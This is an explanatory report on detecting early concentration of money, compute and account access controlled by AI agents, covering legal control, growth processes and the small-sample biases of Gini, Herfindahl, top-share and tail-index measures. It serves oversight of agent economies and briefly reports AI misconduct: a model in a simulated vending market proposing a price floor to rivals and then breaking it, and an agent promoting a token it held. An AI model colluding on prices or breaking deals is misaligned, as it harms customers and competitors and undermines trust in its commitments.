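# Detecting early concentration of resources held by AI agents

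## What concentration among AI agents means and how it can begin

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Some of these actions cost money. Mastercard, Coinbase and others are building payment systems that let software spend without a human at the checkout, as Adebayo reports in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (2026). Agents can also rent the computers they run on and operate email, sales and trading accounts. Concentration is how much of a total a few holders have. The problem is to notice early when a few agents are coming to control most of the resources held by agents, and to tell whether their lead is making them grow faster.

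### Holding without owning

In the United States an AI system is not a legal person, so it has no property rights in the money it spends. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also passed laws that stop judges from recognising AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). A bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would attribute every asset that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. A count by legal title would therefore assign every dollar to a person or a firm, and agents would appear to hold nothing.

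Control is the more useful test of what an agent holds. Lawyers met a similar problem with crypto tokens, which nobody can physically possess, and the Law Commission of England and Wales settled on control as the substitute. JD Supra's *Law Commission's final report on digital assets* explains control as the ability to exclude or permit access to a thing and to put it to its uses. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) lists the practical forms: a private key (the secret code that authorises a transaction), a smart contract (a program that moves assets under preset rules), and an exchange or custodian that exercises control for someone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* aims to help identify owners, so it uses control as evidence of ownership, whereas control is itself the quantity to measure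 when counting what agents hold.

An *agent-held resource* is money, compute or account access that an AI agent can use without a new human decision each time, regardless of who legally owns it. For example, an agent holds a yearly budget if a manager approves it once and then leaves the spending to the agent, but not if the manager must approve each purchase.

Luna is an agent that runs a San Francisco shop for the company Andon Labs. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, lists a bank account, procurement, email and hiring among the things Luna controls. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The money Luna can spend from that bank account is an agent-held resource, even though people and companies bear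 the shop's legal obligations.

Many firms may never give an agent its own balance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that the treasury should keep the cash and give the software only permission to spend within limits. Under that arrangement, an agent's holdings should be counted as its spending limit, so an agent with authority over $5,000 of a $50 million treasury holds $5,000. An agent also holds money if someone could revoke its control but has not yet done so. For example, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet removes human approval from each transaction but does not stop an administrator from shutting down the agent's servers.

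A *holder* is a unit whose resources are counted together, such as an account, an agent or a group of accounts. A *controller* is the person, firm or agent that decides what a set of accounts does. If one firm runs fifty trading agents, there are fifty holders when counted by agent but one when counted by controller.

### Why an early lead might matter, and why it might fade

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence without a sudden takeover, as AI systems control a growing share of economic resources and make more of the economic decisions. It also describes a feedback loop in which economic power shapes policy and regulation, which then generate more economic power. The paper is concerned with AI's share relative to humans', which could grow even if the AI side were a million agents with small, equal balances. Concentration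 among agents probably matters most for the feedback loop, because a large sum under one controller can buy influence that scattered small sums cannot.

Competition could gradually erase an agent's lead. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that might one day pay for their own operation, and lists decaying profit opportunities among the pressures they would face. Rivals can also reduce each other's margins. In a simulated vending market described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The undercutting is an example of competition, though the attempted price-fixing is a reminder that competition can fail.

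Owners can withdraw money from their agents. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet from which the developer can withdraw, and a two-wallet scheme in which an agent passes on part of its surplus above a threshold. They expect such arrangements to appear early because developers profit from them. Withdrawals would limit what agents hold but would not stop the same wealth from accumulating with a few owners.

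### Luck, size advantage and lasting differences

A single case is weak evidence of how agents become rich. Terminal of Truths, an agent with a crypto wallet, promoted a token it held until the holding was worth over $1 million, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). The agent may have been lucky, its early gains may have drawn an audience that made later promotion easier, or it may have been unusually good at promotion. These explanations correspond to three general processes that can concentrate resources.

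**Luck** alone can concentrate resources. Suppose all agents are identical and each agent's balance is multiplied by a random factor every period. All agents have the same odds of a 10 per cent gain, which brings $10 to an agent holding $100 and $100 to an agent holding $1,000. Balances drift apart because some agents draw several good factors in a row and no mechanism brings the balances back together. The *chance benchmark* is the concentration that identical agents would reach through random gains and losses alone.

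Experiments that run the same model repeatedly show that identical agents with identical starts can end up with very different results. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had each model run a simulated software company for 500 days, three times, starting with $1 million each time. Even the strongest models did not make a profit in every run. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave each model five attempts at running a simulated vending machine, and even top models sometimes failed to sell a single item. The runs did not compete with one another, so they don't measure concentration in a market.

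A holder has a **size advantage** when already having more makes its holdings grow at a faster rate. This could happen if people and companies with more money have access to more powerful, compute-hungry agents, as *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests they may. It could also happen through copying. In the scheme that Qu and colleagues outline, an agent can rent a server and start a second earning copy only if its capital exceeds a "replication budget". The advantage may disappear well above that threshold. If twice the money buys twice the copies and earns twice the income, the larger holder gains more dollars but grows at the same rate.

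Size can also limit further growth. CEO-Bench includes a networking effect, in which existing customer groups help bring in new prospects, and a saturation effect, which slows recruitment as a market fills up. Claude Opus 4.8 initially built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 but fell to zero customers mid-simulation, while Fable 5 kept its smaller base throughout.

A **lasting difference** is faster growth caused by a stable trait of the agent, such as a better model or strategy. The agent's holdings grow faster whatever their size, so it would pull ahead from any starting balance. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites preliminary studies in which more capable agents secured significantly better outcomes in negotiations.

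The trait has to last, and trading contests give some reason to doubt that it will. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that DeepSeek's model finished second in Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest among six models. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, a six-week trial of ten models that began in April 2026, a DeepSeek model came last, losing 15.1 per cent. The contests were months apart and set up differently, so the comparison is loose, but one good result is still poor evidence of a lasting difference.

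### Four agents, one result

The table shows the balances of four invented agents, each starting with $100, over three periods. Each cell gives the starting balance and then the balance after each period, in dollars.

| Agent | Luck | Size advantage | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 100 → 400 → 800 | 100 → 160 → 320 → 800 | 100 → 200 → 400 → 800 |
| B | 100 → 400 → 200 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 → 100 |
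| C | 100 → 50 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 → 100 |
| D | 100 → 200 → 50 → 12.50 | 100 → 62.50 → 31.25 → 12.50 | 100 → 50 → 25 → 12.50 |

In the luck case, every agent's balance is multiplied each period by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4, all equally likely. Agent B leads after one period but ends with the balance it started with.

Under the size advantage, an agent's growth depends only on its balance. A balance of $100 stays the same, $160 doubles, and $320 grows to two and a half times its size, while $62.50 falls by half and $31.25 falls by 60 per cent. Four agents with equal balances would stay equal under this rule, so the first gap has to arise by chance. In period one, A happens to gain $60 and D happens to lose $37.50, and the rule then widens the gap.

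In the case of a lasting difference, A has a strategy that doubles its money every period, B and C break even, and D has a strategy that loses half. Their balances have no effect on these rates.

All three processes end at $800, $100, $100 and $12.50, with A holding 79 per cent of the total. Any inequality measure that uses only the final balances, including the Gini and Herfindahl indices, therefore gives the same value for all three.

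The processes give different results if somebody swaps the balances of A and D just before the last period. With a size advantage, D starts the period with $320 and grows to $800, while A shrinks to $12.50. With a lasting difference, D starts with $400 and loses half of it, while A starts with $25 and doubles it. With luck alone, the swap changes who has the money but doesn't change either agent's odds.

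### Level and dynamic

The *level* of concentration is how unequal holdings are now, while the *dynamic* is whether that inequality feeds itself, so that holding more causes faster growth. All three columns of the table end at the same level, but inequality feeds itself only in the size advantage column. A rising level doesn't establish that this is happening, because luck and lasting differences can also raise it.

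A low level of concentration is not reassuring either. After one period, the largest holder has 53 per cent of the total under luck, 44 per cent under the lasting difference and 38 per cent under the size advantage. An alarm set at 40 per cent would go off in the two cases without feedback but not in the one with it. Different invented numbers would change the order, but the example shows that measuring the level of concentration is no substitute for identifying how it grows.

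Studying how concentration develops requires each agent's growth rate, which is the change in its balance over a period divided by its balance at the start. If one agent goes from $1,000 to $1,050 and another from $100 to $110, the larger agent gains more dollars but grows by only 5 per cent, while the smaller grows by 10 per cent.

Logarithms make growth rates easier to compare over several periods. They can be read as counts of doublings. Counting from $100, a balance of $200 is at 1, $400 is at 2 and $800 is at 3, while $50 is at −1 and $12.50 is at −3. Equal percentage changes become equal steps, whatever the starting balance. Gains and losses also cancel properly. If a balance doubles and then halves, it is back where it began, and the steps of +1 and −1 add up to zero, but the average of +100 per cent and −50 per cent is +25 per cent. Statisticians usually use natural logarithms, in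 which one doubling is about 0.69, but the choice of unit does not affect the comparison.

On this scale, agent A always climbs three steps in total. It climbs 0, then 2, then 1 under luck; about 0.7, then 1, then 1.3 under the size advantage; and 1 each time under the lasting difference. A size advantage would make growth speed up as the balance rises, but three observations of one agent could easily show that pattern by chance.

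### Snapshots and panels

A *snapshot* records what every holder has at one moment, while a *panel* follows the same holders over several periods. The last balance in each cell of the table is a snapshot, and the full paths are a panel.

A snapshot of agents' holdings leaves out how those holdings changed over time. In Alpha Arena, a real contest, six models each started with $10,000. At the end, Qwen3 MAX had $12,231, DeepSeek had $10,489, and the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. These final figures don't show that DeepSeek had earlier been in the lead with over $13,000.

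Several snapshots form a panel only if they identify each holder consistently. In the luck column, the largest balance after each period is $400, then $400, then $800. B held the first $400 and A held the second, but without names this looks like one leader whose balance stayed flat and then doubled.

The same gap limits one of the few large datasets on inequality among agents. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve days of posts from Moltbook, a forum designed for AI agents. It measures upvotes, which reflect attention rather than money, and the platform did little to verify that agents ran the accounts. The top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter.

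This may be early attention attracting more attention, but early accounts also had more days to collect votes, and they may have had more skilled operators, help from the platform or better posts. Price and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had only cumulative totals, not daily records of each account's votes.

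## Gini, Herfindahl and top shares, and their errors in small samples

Economists most often measure the level of concentration with the Gini index, the Herfindahl index and top shares, all of which can be computed from a single snapshot. These indices often give conflicting results for the same list of holdings. When the list is short or incomplete, they also err in different directions, so someone who relies on only one of them can mistake a change in coverage for a change in how resources are distributed.

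### Ten agents, four numbers

Suppose ten agents share $200. Nine of them hold $10 each and the tenth holds $110.

The *top share* is the fraction of the total held by the largest holder or largest few holders. Here the largest agent has $110 of $200, or 55 per cent. An analyst can define the top group as a number of holders (the top four) or a percentage of them (the top 1 per cent), and the two versions behave differently when the number of accounts changes.

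The *Gini index* is the average difference between the balances of two agents picked at random, divided by twice the mean balance. The same agent can be picked twice. For example, if nine agents hold $10 each and one holds $110, the ten agents make 100 ordered pairs. The large agent is paired with a small one in 18 of them, where the difference is $100, and the other 82 pairs have no difference. The average difference is $18 and twice the mean is $40, so the Gini is 18/40 = 0.45.

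The Gini can also be calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the poorest 10 per cent of holders, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The curve is a straight diagonal when all holdings are equal and sags below that diagonal when they are not. The Gini is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, or equivalently 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

The *Herfindahl index* (HHI) is the sum of squared shares. If nine agents hold 5 per cent each and a tenth holds 55 per cent, the HHI is 9 × 0.05² + 0.55² = 0.325, or 3,250 on the 10,000-point scale. The tenth agent contributes 0.3025 of the 0.325.

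If m holders have equal shares and everyone else has nothing, the HHI is 1/m. *XRP Network and Proposal of Flow Index* (2021) describes 1/HHI as a measure of the *effective number* of holders. For the ten agents it is 1/0.325, or about 3.1, so their money is about as concentrated as it would be among three equal agents.

### Which holdings move each index

Moving a dollar from a poorer agent to a richer one raises both the Gini and the HHI. The Gini rises in proportion to the number of places between the two agents in the ranking, while the HHI rises roughly in proportion to the gap between their balances. If two small agents are 500 places apart but have nearly equal balances, a transfer between them therefore raises the Gini a good deal but barely changes the HHI.

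If the large agent in the example keeps its $110 and the other $90 is rearranged so that five agents have $2 each and four have $20 each, the Gini rises from 0.45 to 0.63. The HHI rises only from 0.325 to 0.343, and the top share stays at 55 per cent. Someone who tracked only the Gini would report a sharp rise in concentration, although the large agent gained nothing.

Top shares have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how the money is split within the top group. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) gives the example of an industry in which one firm has half the market, three have 10 per cent each and twenty have 1 per cent each. The top eight firms have 84 per cent. Eight firms with 10.5 per cent each would also have 84 per cent, though no firm would dominate. The HHI distinguishes the two industries, at 2,820 for the first and about 900 for the second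 if its remaining firms have 1 per cent each.

The main worry about AI agents is that one controller could hold large sums, so the HHI and the largest holder's share are more relevant than the Gini. But people quote the Gini most often, so its failings are worth knowing in detail.

### Empty accounts

Software accounts are cheap to open, and many of them may never receive any money. Each one pushes up the Gini.

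The Lorenz curve shows by how much. Call the fraction of empty accounts p₀, and call the Gini among the accounts with money G_active. Empty accounts go at the poor end of the line, where they add a flat stretch at zero and squeeze the old curve into the remaining width, 1 − p₀. The area under the curve shrinks by the same factor. Since 1 − G is twice that area,

1 − G = (1 − p₀) × (1 − G_active),

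which rearranges to

G = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × G_active.

If 85 per cent of accounts are empty and the Gini among the rest is a moderate 0.4, the overall Gini is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. A sign-up campaign that adds empty accounts could therefore raise the Gini from 0.4 to 0.91 even if no agent gained any resources.

The HHI doesn't have this problem, because the square of a zero share is zero. A short derivation makes the reason clearer and will also help with small samples. Write m for the mean holding and n for the number of holders, so that the total is nm. A holder with x has a share of x/(nm), and the HHI is the sum of all the x² divided by n²m². The sum of the x² is n times their average, and the average of the squares equals m² plus the variance. Therefore

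HHI = (m² + variance)/(nm²) = (1 + CV²)/n,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of holdings divided by their mean.

For the ten agents, the standard deviation is $30 and the mean is $20, so CV is 1.5 and the HHI is (1 + 2.25)/10 = 0.325, as before. Adding ten empty accounts halves the mean to $10 and raises CV² from 2.25 to 5.5, so the HHI is 6.5/20, which is again 0.325. Holdings are more uneven relative to their mean, which doubles the numerator, but the number of accounts also doubles. If the added accounts hold a few cents each, the HHI barely changes.

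Meanwhile, the Gini has risen from 0.45 to 0.725. The largest agent's share is still 55 per cent, but the share of the top 10 per cent has risen to 60 per cent, because a tenth of twenty accounts is two.

Excluding empty accounts isn't always right, since some may belong to agents that lost everything. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, 2026), which also derives the empty-account formula, models agents that compete for a fixed total. The agents trade in random pairs, the richer one gains at the poorer one's expense, and an agent that reaches zero is out for good. If the advantage grows no faster than in proportion to holdings, the distribution of survivors' holdings relative to their average can settle into a fixed shape. The Gini among survivors then stays constant, while the overall Gini keeps rising towards 1 only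 because more and more agents have nothing.

The HHI helps distinguish these bankruptcies from accounts that never had money. When the advantage in the model is exactly proportional to holdings, the survivors' holdings typically settle into an exponential distribution, whose CV is 1. The HHI is then about 2 divided by the number of survivors, so it rises from 0.002 to 0.02 as the number of survivors falls from 1,000 to 100. Adding 900 empty accounts to 100 funded ones would not change the HHI. If the Gini rises while the HHI stays flat, that suggests new empty accounts or changes among small holders. If both rise along with p₀, agents may be going bankrupt.

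The Gini and the HHI can lie far apart. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) studied a blockchain network that pays participants for running AI models and for grading other participants' models. Their data cover 121,567 wallets in 64 marketplaces, called subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. They measured stake, meaning the tokens that a wallet has locked up in a subnet. The average Gini across subnets was 0.98, which is close to the value for a monopoly. The average HHI was 0.14, equivalent to about seven equal holders, and the median was 0.09, equivalent to about eleven. The indices differ because a few large wallets held most of the stake while the many others held almost nothing, and only the HHI indicates roughly how many large wallets there were.

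Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, also found that subnets with more wallets had a lower HHI (a correlation of −0.67). They conclude that greater scale spreads power more widely. Some of that pattern arises because the HHI has n in its denominator, so a subnet with twice as many wallets and the same CV has half the HHI. Even in some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, fewer than 1 per cent of the wallets held a majority of the stake.

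### The ceiling on the Gini

The Gini cannot reach 1 when there are few holders. If one of n agents has everything, p₀ is (n − 1)/n and the Gini among active agents is 0, so the formula gives G = (n − 1)/n. Total monopoly therefore gives a Gini of 0.75 among four agents, 0.9 among ten and 0.99 among a hundred. A Gini of 0.75 could mean total monopoly on a small platform but much milder concentration on a large one.

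The usual correction is to multiply the Gini by n/(n − 1). The Gini is based on the average gap across all n² ordered pairs of agents, including n pairs that match an agent with itself and always have a gap of zero. Leaving those pairs out means dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n², so a monopoly scores 1 whatever the number of agents. For the ten agents, the corrected Gini is 0.45 × 10/9 = 0.5.

Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, argues that economists have often misread trends in industry concentration because they neglected this problem. When firms leave an industry, n falls and so does the Gini's maximum, so the raw Gini can drop while the market is consolidating. In his example of shipping cartels, an apparent difference in the relative sizes of firms between large and small cartels disappears once he adjusts the Gini and controls for market characteristics.

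The correction addresses only the part of the error that depends solely on n, which *A discreet approach to study the distribution-free downward biases of Gini coefficient* (2013) calls distribution-free. Deltas reports that the remaining bias can be positive or negative. When holdings follow a gamma distribution, a family of moderately skewed curves, the corrected Gini is right on average. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) shows that it is too high on average when the population combines several groups, each with its own gamma distribution. Agents could easily form such a population, with one group spending small sums for consumers and another spending company budgets. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) refines the n/(n − 1) factor with a second-order approximation, but this too corrects only modest errors.

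### Seeing only some of the agents

Incomplete records are a separate problem. If a platform has ten agents, a Gini of 0.45 calculated from all ten balances is exact, but a monitor with only five of the balances has to estimate the rest.

If the monitor samples five of the ten agents at random, half of the possible samples include the large agent. The table shows what it would compute.

| Measure | All ten agents | Five, including the large agent | Five, missing it | Average over samples |
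|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Gini × n/(n − 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.556 | 0.200 | 0.378 |
| Largest agent's share | 55% | 73% | 20% | 47% |

No single sample gives an estimate close to the true value. On average the Gini is too low, even after the correction, and the HHI is too high. Both errors also appear in much larger samples. The Gini's error is related to very large holders, and the HHI's to simple division.

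### A growing sample can fake a trend in the Gini

The Gini's error is worst when a few holdings are enormous. The tail index α describes how quickly large holders thin out. The fraction of holders with more than x falls as x to the power −α. At α = 1.1, about one in 12.6 of the holders above a given amount also has more than ten times that amount. Each tier of holders ten times larger therefore has 79 per cent as much money in total as the tier below. If all holdings follow this rule (a Pareto distribution), the top 0.1 per cent of holders have more than half of everything. A random sample of 1,000 agents includes, on average, one member of that group.

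Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, simulated 100 million samples at each of several sizes from exactly this distribution, whose true Gini is 0.833. The average estimate was 0.711 for samples of 1,000, 0.750 for samples of 10,000, and still only 0.802 for samples of 10 million. The correction for the ceiling doesn't remove this bias, because their formula already divides by n − 1. At n = 1,000, that correction changes the estimate by only a tenth of a per cent.

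Most samples miss the largest holders and give a Gini that is too low. A few samples include one and give a Gini that is too high, but the Gini can't exceed 1, so these overestimates are too small to offset the underestimates.

This could mislead a monitor of AI agents. Suppose it starts with records on 1,000 agents and extends its coverage to 10,000 as more platforms share data. If the holdings behave like the simulated ones, its Gini will rise by about 0.04 although nothing about the agents has changed. A growing population can also raise the Gini. If new agents keep arriving and their holdings follow the same distribution, a few will eventually hold more than any earlier agent. The agents' money has then really become more concentrated, but that isn't evidence that larger agents have begun to grow faster.

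Without assuming anything about the distribution, the monitor can draw many random sets of 1,000 agents from its later records and compare their average Gini with the earlier figure, so that both numbers have the same bias. The comparison is fair only if the first 1,000 agents were a random selection, but early records often start with the biggest platforms.

### Top shares

In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) found a still larger error in the share of the top 1 per cent. For a Pareto distribution, the true share of the top fraction q is q^((α − 1)/α), which is 65.8 per cent for the top 1 per cent at α = 1.1. In their samples of 1,000, the measured share averaged 40.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

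| Holders in each sample | Average Gini (Fontanari and colleagues) | Average share of the top 1% (Taleb and Douady) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 53.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.790 | 58.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.802 | 59.2% |
| True value | 0.833 | 65.8% |

Taleb and Douady warn that such figures make concentration seem to be rising when it was there all along, and they object to year-on-year comparisons that don't adjust for sample size. They also prove that averaging over groups increases the underestimate. For example, suppose two platforms each have 100 agents holding $1,000 in total. Two agents on the first platform hold $300 each, while every agent on the second holds $10. The top 1 per cent is one agent on each platform, with 30 per cent of the money on the first and 1 per cent on the second, for an average of 15.5 per cent. If the platforms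 are pooled, the top 1 per cent is the two $300 agents, who hold 30 per cent of the combined total. An agency that averaged the two platforms' top-1-per-cent shares would therefore understate concentration by about half.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on how heavy-tailed their holdings are. A tail index of 1.1 is a severe case. Taleb and Douady note that published estimates for wealth are nearer 2, although they think 1.1 can't be ruled out. The bias becomes weak near 2 if one tail index fits the whole population.

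A top share defined by a *number* of holders can instead be too high in a small sample. If 1,000 agents hold equal amounts, the top holder's share is 0.1 per cent of the total, but it is 2 per cent in a sample of 50 agents.

### The HHI errs upwards

The HHI has the same weakness as the share of a fixed number of holders, since each agent's share is calculated from the sample's total, which leaves out most of the money. The formula HHI = (1 + CV²)/n gives the size of the error. If a sample of 50 agents from a population of 1,000 has the same CV as the population, its HHI is twenty times too high because n is 50 instead of 1,000. With a CV of 1, for example, the true HHI is 0.002 and the sample gives 0.04, so the effective number of holders appears to be 25 when it is really 500.

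Extending coverage tends to lower the HHI and raise the Gini, so a monitor whose records are growing could report either falling or rising concentration, depending on which index it uses.

If the monitor knows how many agents exist, it can correct the sample HHI by multiplying it by 50/1,000, which is the same as dividing by 20. This assumes that the sample and the population have the same CV. With a heavy tail they usually don't, because small samples tend to miss the largest holders, which make the CV large. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) shows that when the tail index α lies between 1 and 2, the typical HHI of K holders shrinks as K to the power −2(α − 1)/α, which is slower than 1/K. Going from 50 holders to 1,000 therefore reduces the HHI by a factor of about 7 at α = 1.5 and only 1.7 at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, the uncorrected HHI would be about 1.7 times too high, enough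 for a modest false alarm, but a monitor that divided it by 20 would report a value more than ten times too low and could miss serious concentration.

### Assuming a distribution

Taleb and Douady, like Fontanari and colleagues, recommend assuming a type of distribution, estimating its parameters, and calculating the index from those parameters rather than directly from the sample. For a Pareto distribution the Gini is 1/(2α − 1), so only the tail index α needs to be estimated. Fontanari and colleagues estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed holdings most probable. In their simulations, the resulting Gini averaged 0.833 at every sample size from 1,000 upwards.

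An estimate that is right on average can still be off in any one sample. Their variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for a sample of 1,000 agents at α = 1.1, and about 0.15 for 100 agents. They also calculate that at α = 1.2 the direct method would need at least 80 million observations to miss by more than 0.02 no more often than the likelihood method does with 100. That is less impressive than it sounds, because with 100 observations the likelihood estimate itself misses by that much most of the time.

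A larger weakness is that the simulated data followed a Pareto distribution. If the natural logarithms of holdings instead follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the true Gini is 0.52. In a typical sample of 1,000 agents, the logarithm of the smallest holding is about 3.2 below the average logarithm. An analyst who fitted a Pareto curve to the whole sample would get a tail index of about 0.31, and the formula would return a Gini of −2.6. That value is impossible, so the analyst would notice the error, but a milder mismatch could give a wrong Gini that looks reasonable.

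The estimated top share is also sensitive to the tail index, α, even when the assumed distribution is correct. The implied share of the top 1 per cent is 66 per cent at α = 1.1, 35 per cent at 1.3 and 22 per cent at 1.5. Estimating α to within 0.2 is hard with few large holders. Taleb and Douady advise leaning towards the low end of the plausible range, because an error in that direction doesn't hide concentration.

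Other remedies assume less or suit other data:

- Fontanari and colleagues offer a correction that keeps the directly computed Gini and adds an estimate of its typical shortfall. It clearly reduced the error in simulated samples of up to 1,000, but it still requires the tail index, and they urge caution for that reason.
- Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and Correcting the Bias in the Estimation of the Gini Measure*, propose corrections that recompute the index on many reshuffled or reduced versions of the sample. They recommend them for heavy tails in particular. Reusing the sample can't supply a giant that it never contained, however.
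- For whole-number data, such as how many accounts each agent operates, *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) estimates the bias under a Poisson or geometric distribution and subtracts it. This reduced the bias in simulations, again with data from the distribution that the method assumed.

### Twenty-two agents on AITRAP

Many of these problems appear in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026), a nine-day study of AITRAP. AITRAP is an online arena, launched in October 2026, in which 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. Each agent occupies a "seat" and runs a different large language model. The study reported a Gini of about 0.58 and a fall in the share of the top four seats from 97.2 to 49.4 per cent.

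Both figures describe an activity score that the platform calculates for each seat, not wealth. The credits in each seat's account could be distributed quite differently. The choice of measure affects the result. When Lei and Lei counted reasoning steps instead, the Gini was 0.745. One seat scored 7,782 with eight steps, while another scored 178 with 3,533 steps.

The two headline figures also cover different dates. Lei and Lei computed activity Ginis of 0.582, 0.579 and 0.577 for 22, 24 and 25 October. The top-four share of 97.2 per cent comes from 19 October, before the platform changed its rules, and they report no Gini for that day. The nearly constant Gini therefore doesn't contradict the fall in the top-four share. If four of 22 seats had 97.2 per cent of the activity, the Gini on 19 October must have been at least 0.79.

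Lei and Lei don't report an HHI, but the same kind of arithmetic gives a rough one. When four seats accounted for 97.2 per cent of activity, the effective number of seats was at most 4.2. By 25 October the top four had 49.4 per cent and the top ten had at least 92 per cent, which puts the effective number between about 8 and 11. Activity spread from about four seats to about ten, and the other twelve still did very little.

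The Gini of 0.58 is imprecise because it comes from only 22 seats, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.41 to 0.72. Lei and Lei calculated the interval by randomly drawing 22 seats from the actual 22, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the Gini 10,000 times. They point out that the interval can be ignored when describing how unequal the platform was that week, because the data cover every active seat. It matters when estimating what Gini the same rules would tend to produce with other agents, and for that purpose 0.58 is hardly more than a guess. They use the uncorrected formula; the small-sample correction, which multiplies the Gini by 22/21, raises it from 0.577 to 0.604. If some of the seats belong to one entity, as Lei and Lei consider possible, merging them gives a Gini of 0.625 and a top-four share of 56.7 per cent.

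It is unclear why the top-four share fell, and Lei and Lei decline to attribute the fall to any single change. On 19 October the platform cut its top tax rate on daily earnings from 98 to 75 per cent and introduced a 25 per cent rate on the lowest earnings, which had been tax-free. Two days later it raised the rewards for some kinds of contribution and, in the same release, changed how its "explorer" agents choose their next action. Any of these changes could have shifted activity between seats, as could normal fluctuations in the platform's first fortnight.

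The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created and runs AITRAP and posted test contributions through one of its seats. The paper discloses this, excludes the test contributions from the concentration figures, and publishes part of the data. But the public archive has platform snapshots only for 22 to 24 October, so outsiders cannot recheck the 97.2 per cent or the 49.4 per cent.

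## Tail exponents and how few large holders mislead them

The corrections for the Gini index and for top shares need an estimate of the tail index α. A monitor could also track α, since a fall in α means enormous holders are becoming more common relative to large ones. But α describes only the holders above some high threshold, and most groups of agents have few of those.

### What α implies

A distribution has a *Pareto tail*, or power-law tail, if the fraction of large holders with more than x is

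(x/x_min)^(−α),

where x_min is the threshold at which the tail begins. With a threshold of $100 and α = 1.5, 35 per cent of the holders above $100 also have more than $200, 35 per cent of those have more than $400, and so on without limit. At α = 1 the figure is 50 per cent at every doubling, and at α = 3 it is 12.5 per cent.

By the same rule, the holder ranked r has roughly r^(−1/α) times as much as the largest. At α = 1, the second-largest has about half as much as the largest and the third about a third. The largest holder's approximate share of the money in the tail is 1 divided by the sum of these ratios over all ranks, including its own.

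| α | Mean | Variance | Largest of 1,000 holders | Largest of 1,000,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 13% | 7% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 3.6% | 0.34% |
| 3 | finite | finite | 0.67% | 0.007% |

Real samples scatter widely around these shares, and the leader can easily hold several times as much as the rule suggests.

Any real group of agents has a finite mean holding, so an "infinite mean" describes how the average behaves as the group grows. If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, the average never settles down, because every so often a new holder is large enough to raise the average of the whole group. If α is below 1, the largest holder's share also doesn't tend to shrink as more holders are added.

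When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the sample mean converges as the number of holders grows, but the sample variance, which the Herfindahl index depends on, does not. When α is above 2, both converge, and the largest holder's share shrinks quickly as the group grows.

### Two exponents with the same name

Many papers use α for the exponent of the *density*, the number of holders per dollar of holdings near x. If α is instead the tail index, the density falls as x to the power −(α + 1), so the density exponent is one higher than the tail index.

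Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, use the density exponent and report that it typically lies between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2. Someone who read one of their exponents, 2.3, as a tail index would wrongly conclude that the variance is finite, because the actual tail index is 1.3. The formula usually shows which exponent a paper is using. α is the density exponent in p(x) ∝ x^(−α) and the tail index in P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α).

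### The Hill estimator

The standard way to estimate α relies on logarithms. If holdings have a Pareto tail, the natural logarithm of x/x_min follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. An analyst can therefore take the average of these logarithms and turn it upside down:

α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Here k is the number of holders above the threshold (the tail observations), and the hat marks an estimate. This formula is the Hill estimator, and Clauset and colleagues derive an equivalent one by maximum likelihood.

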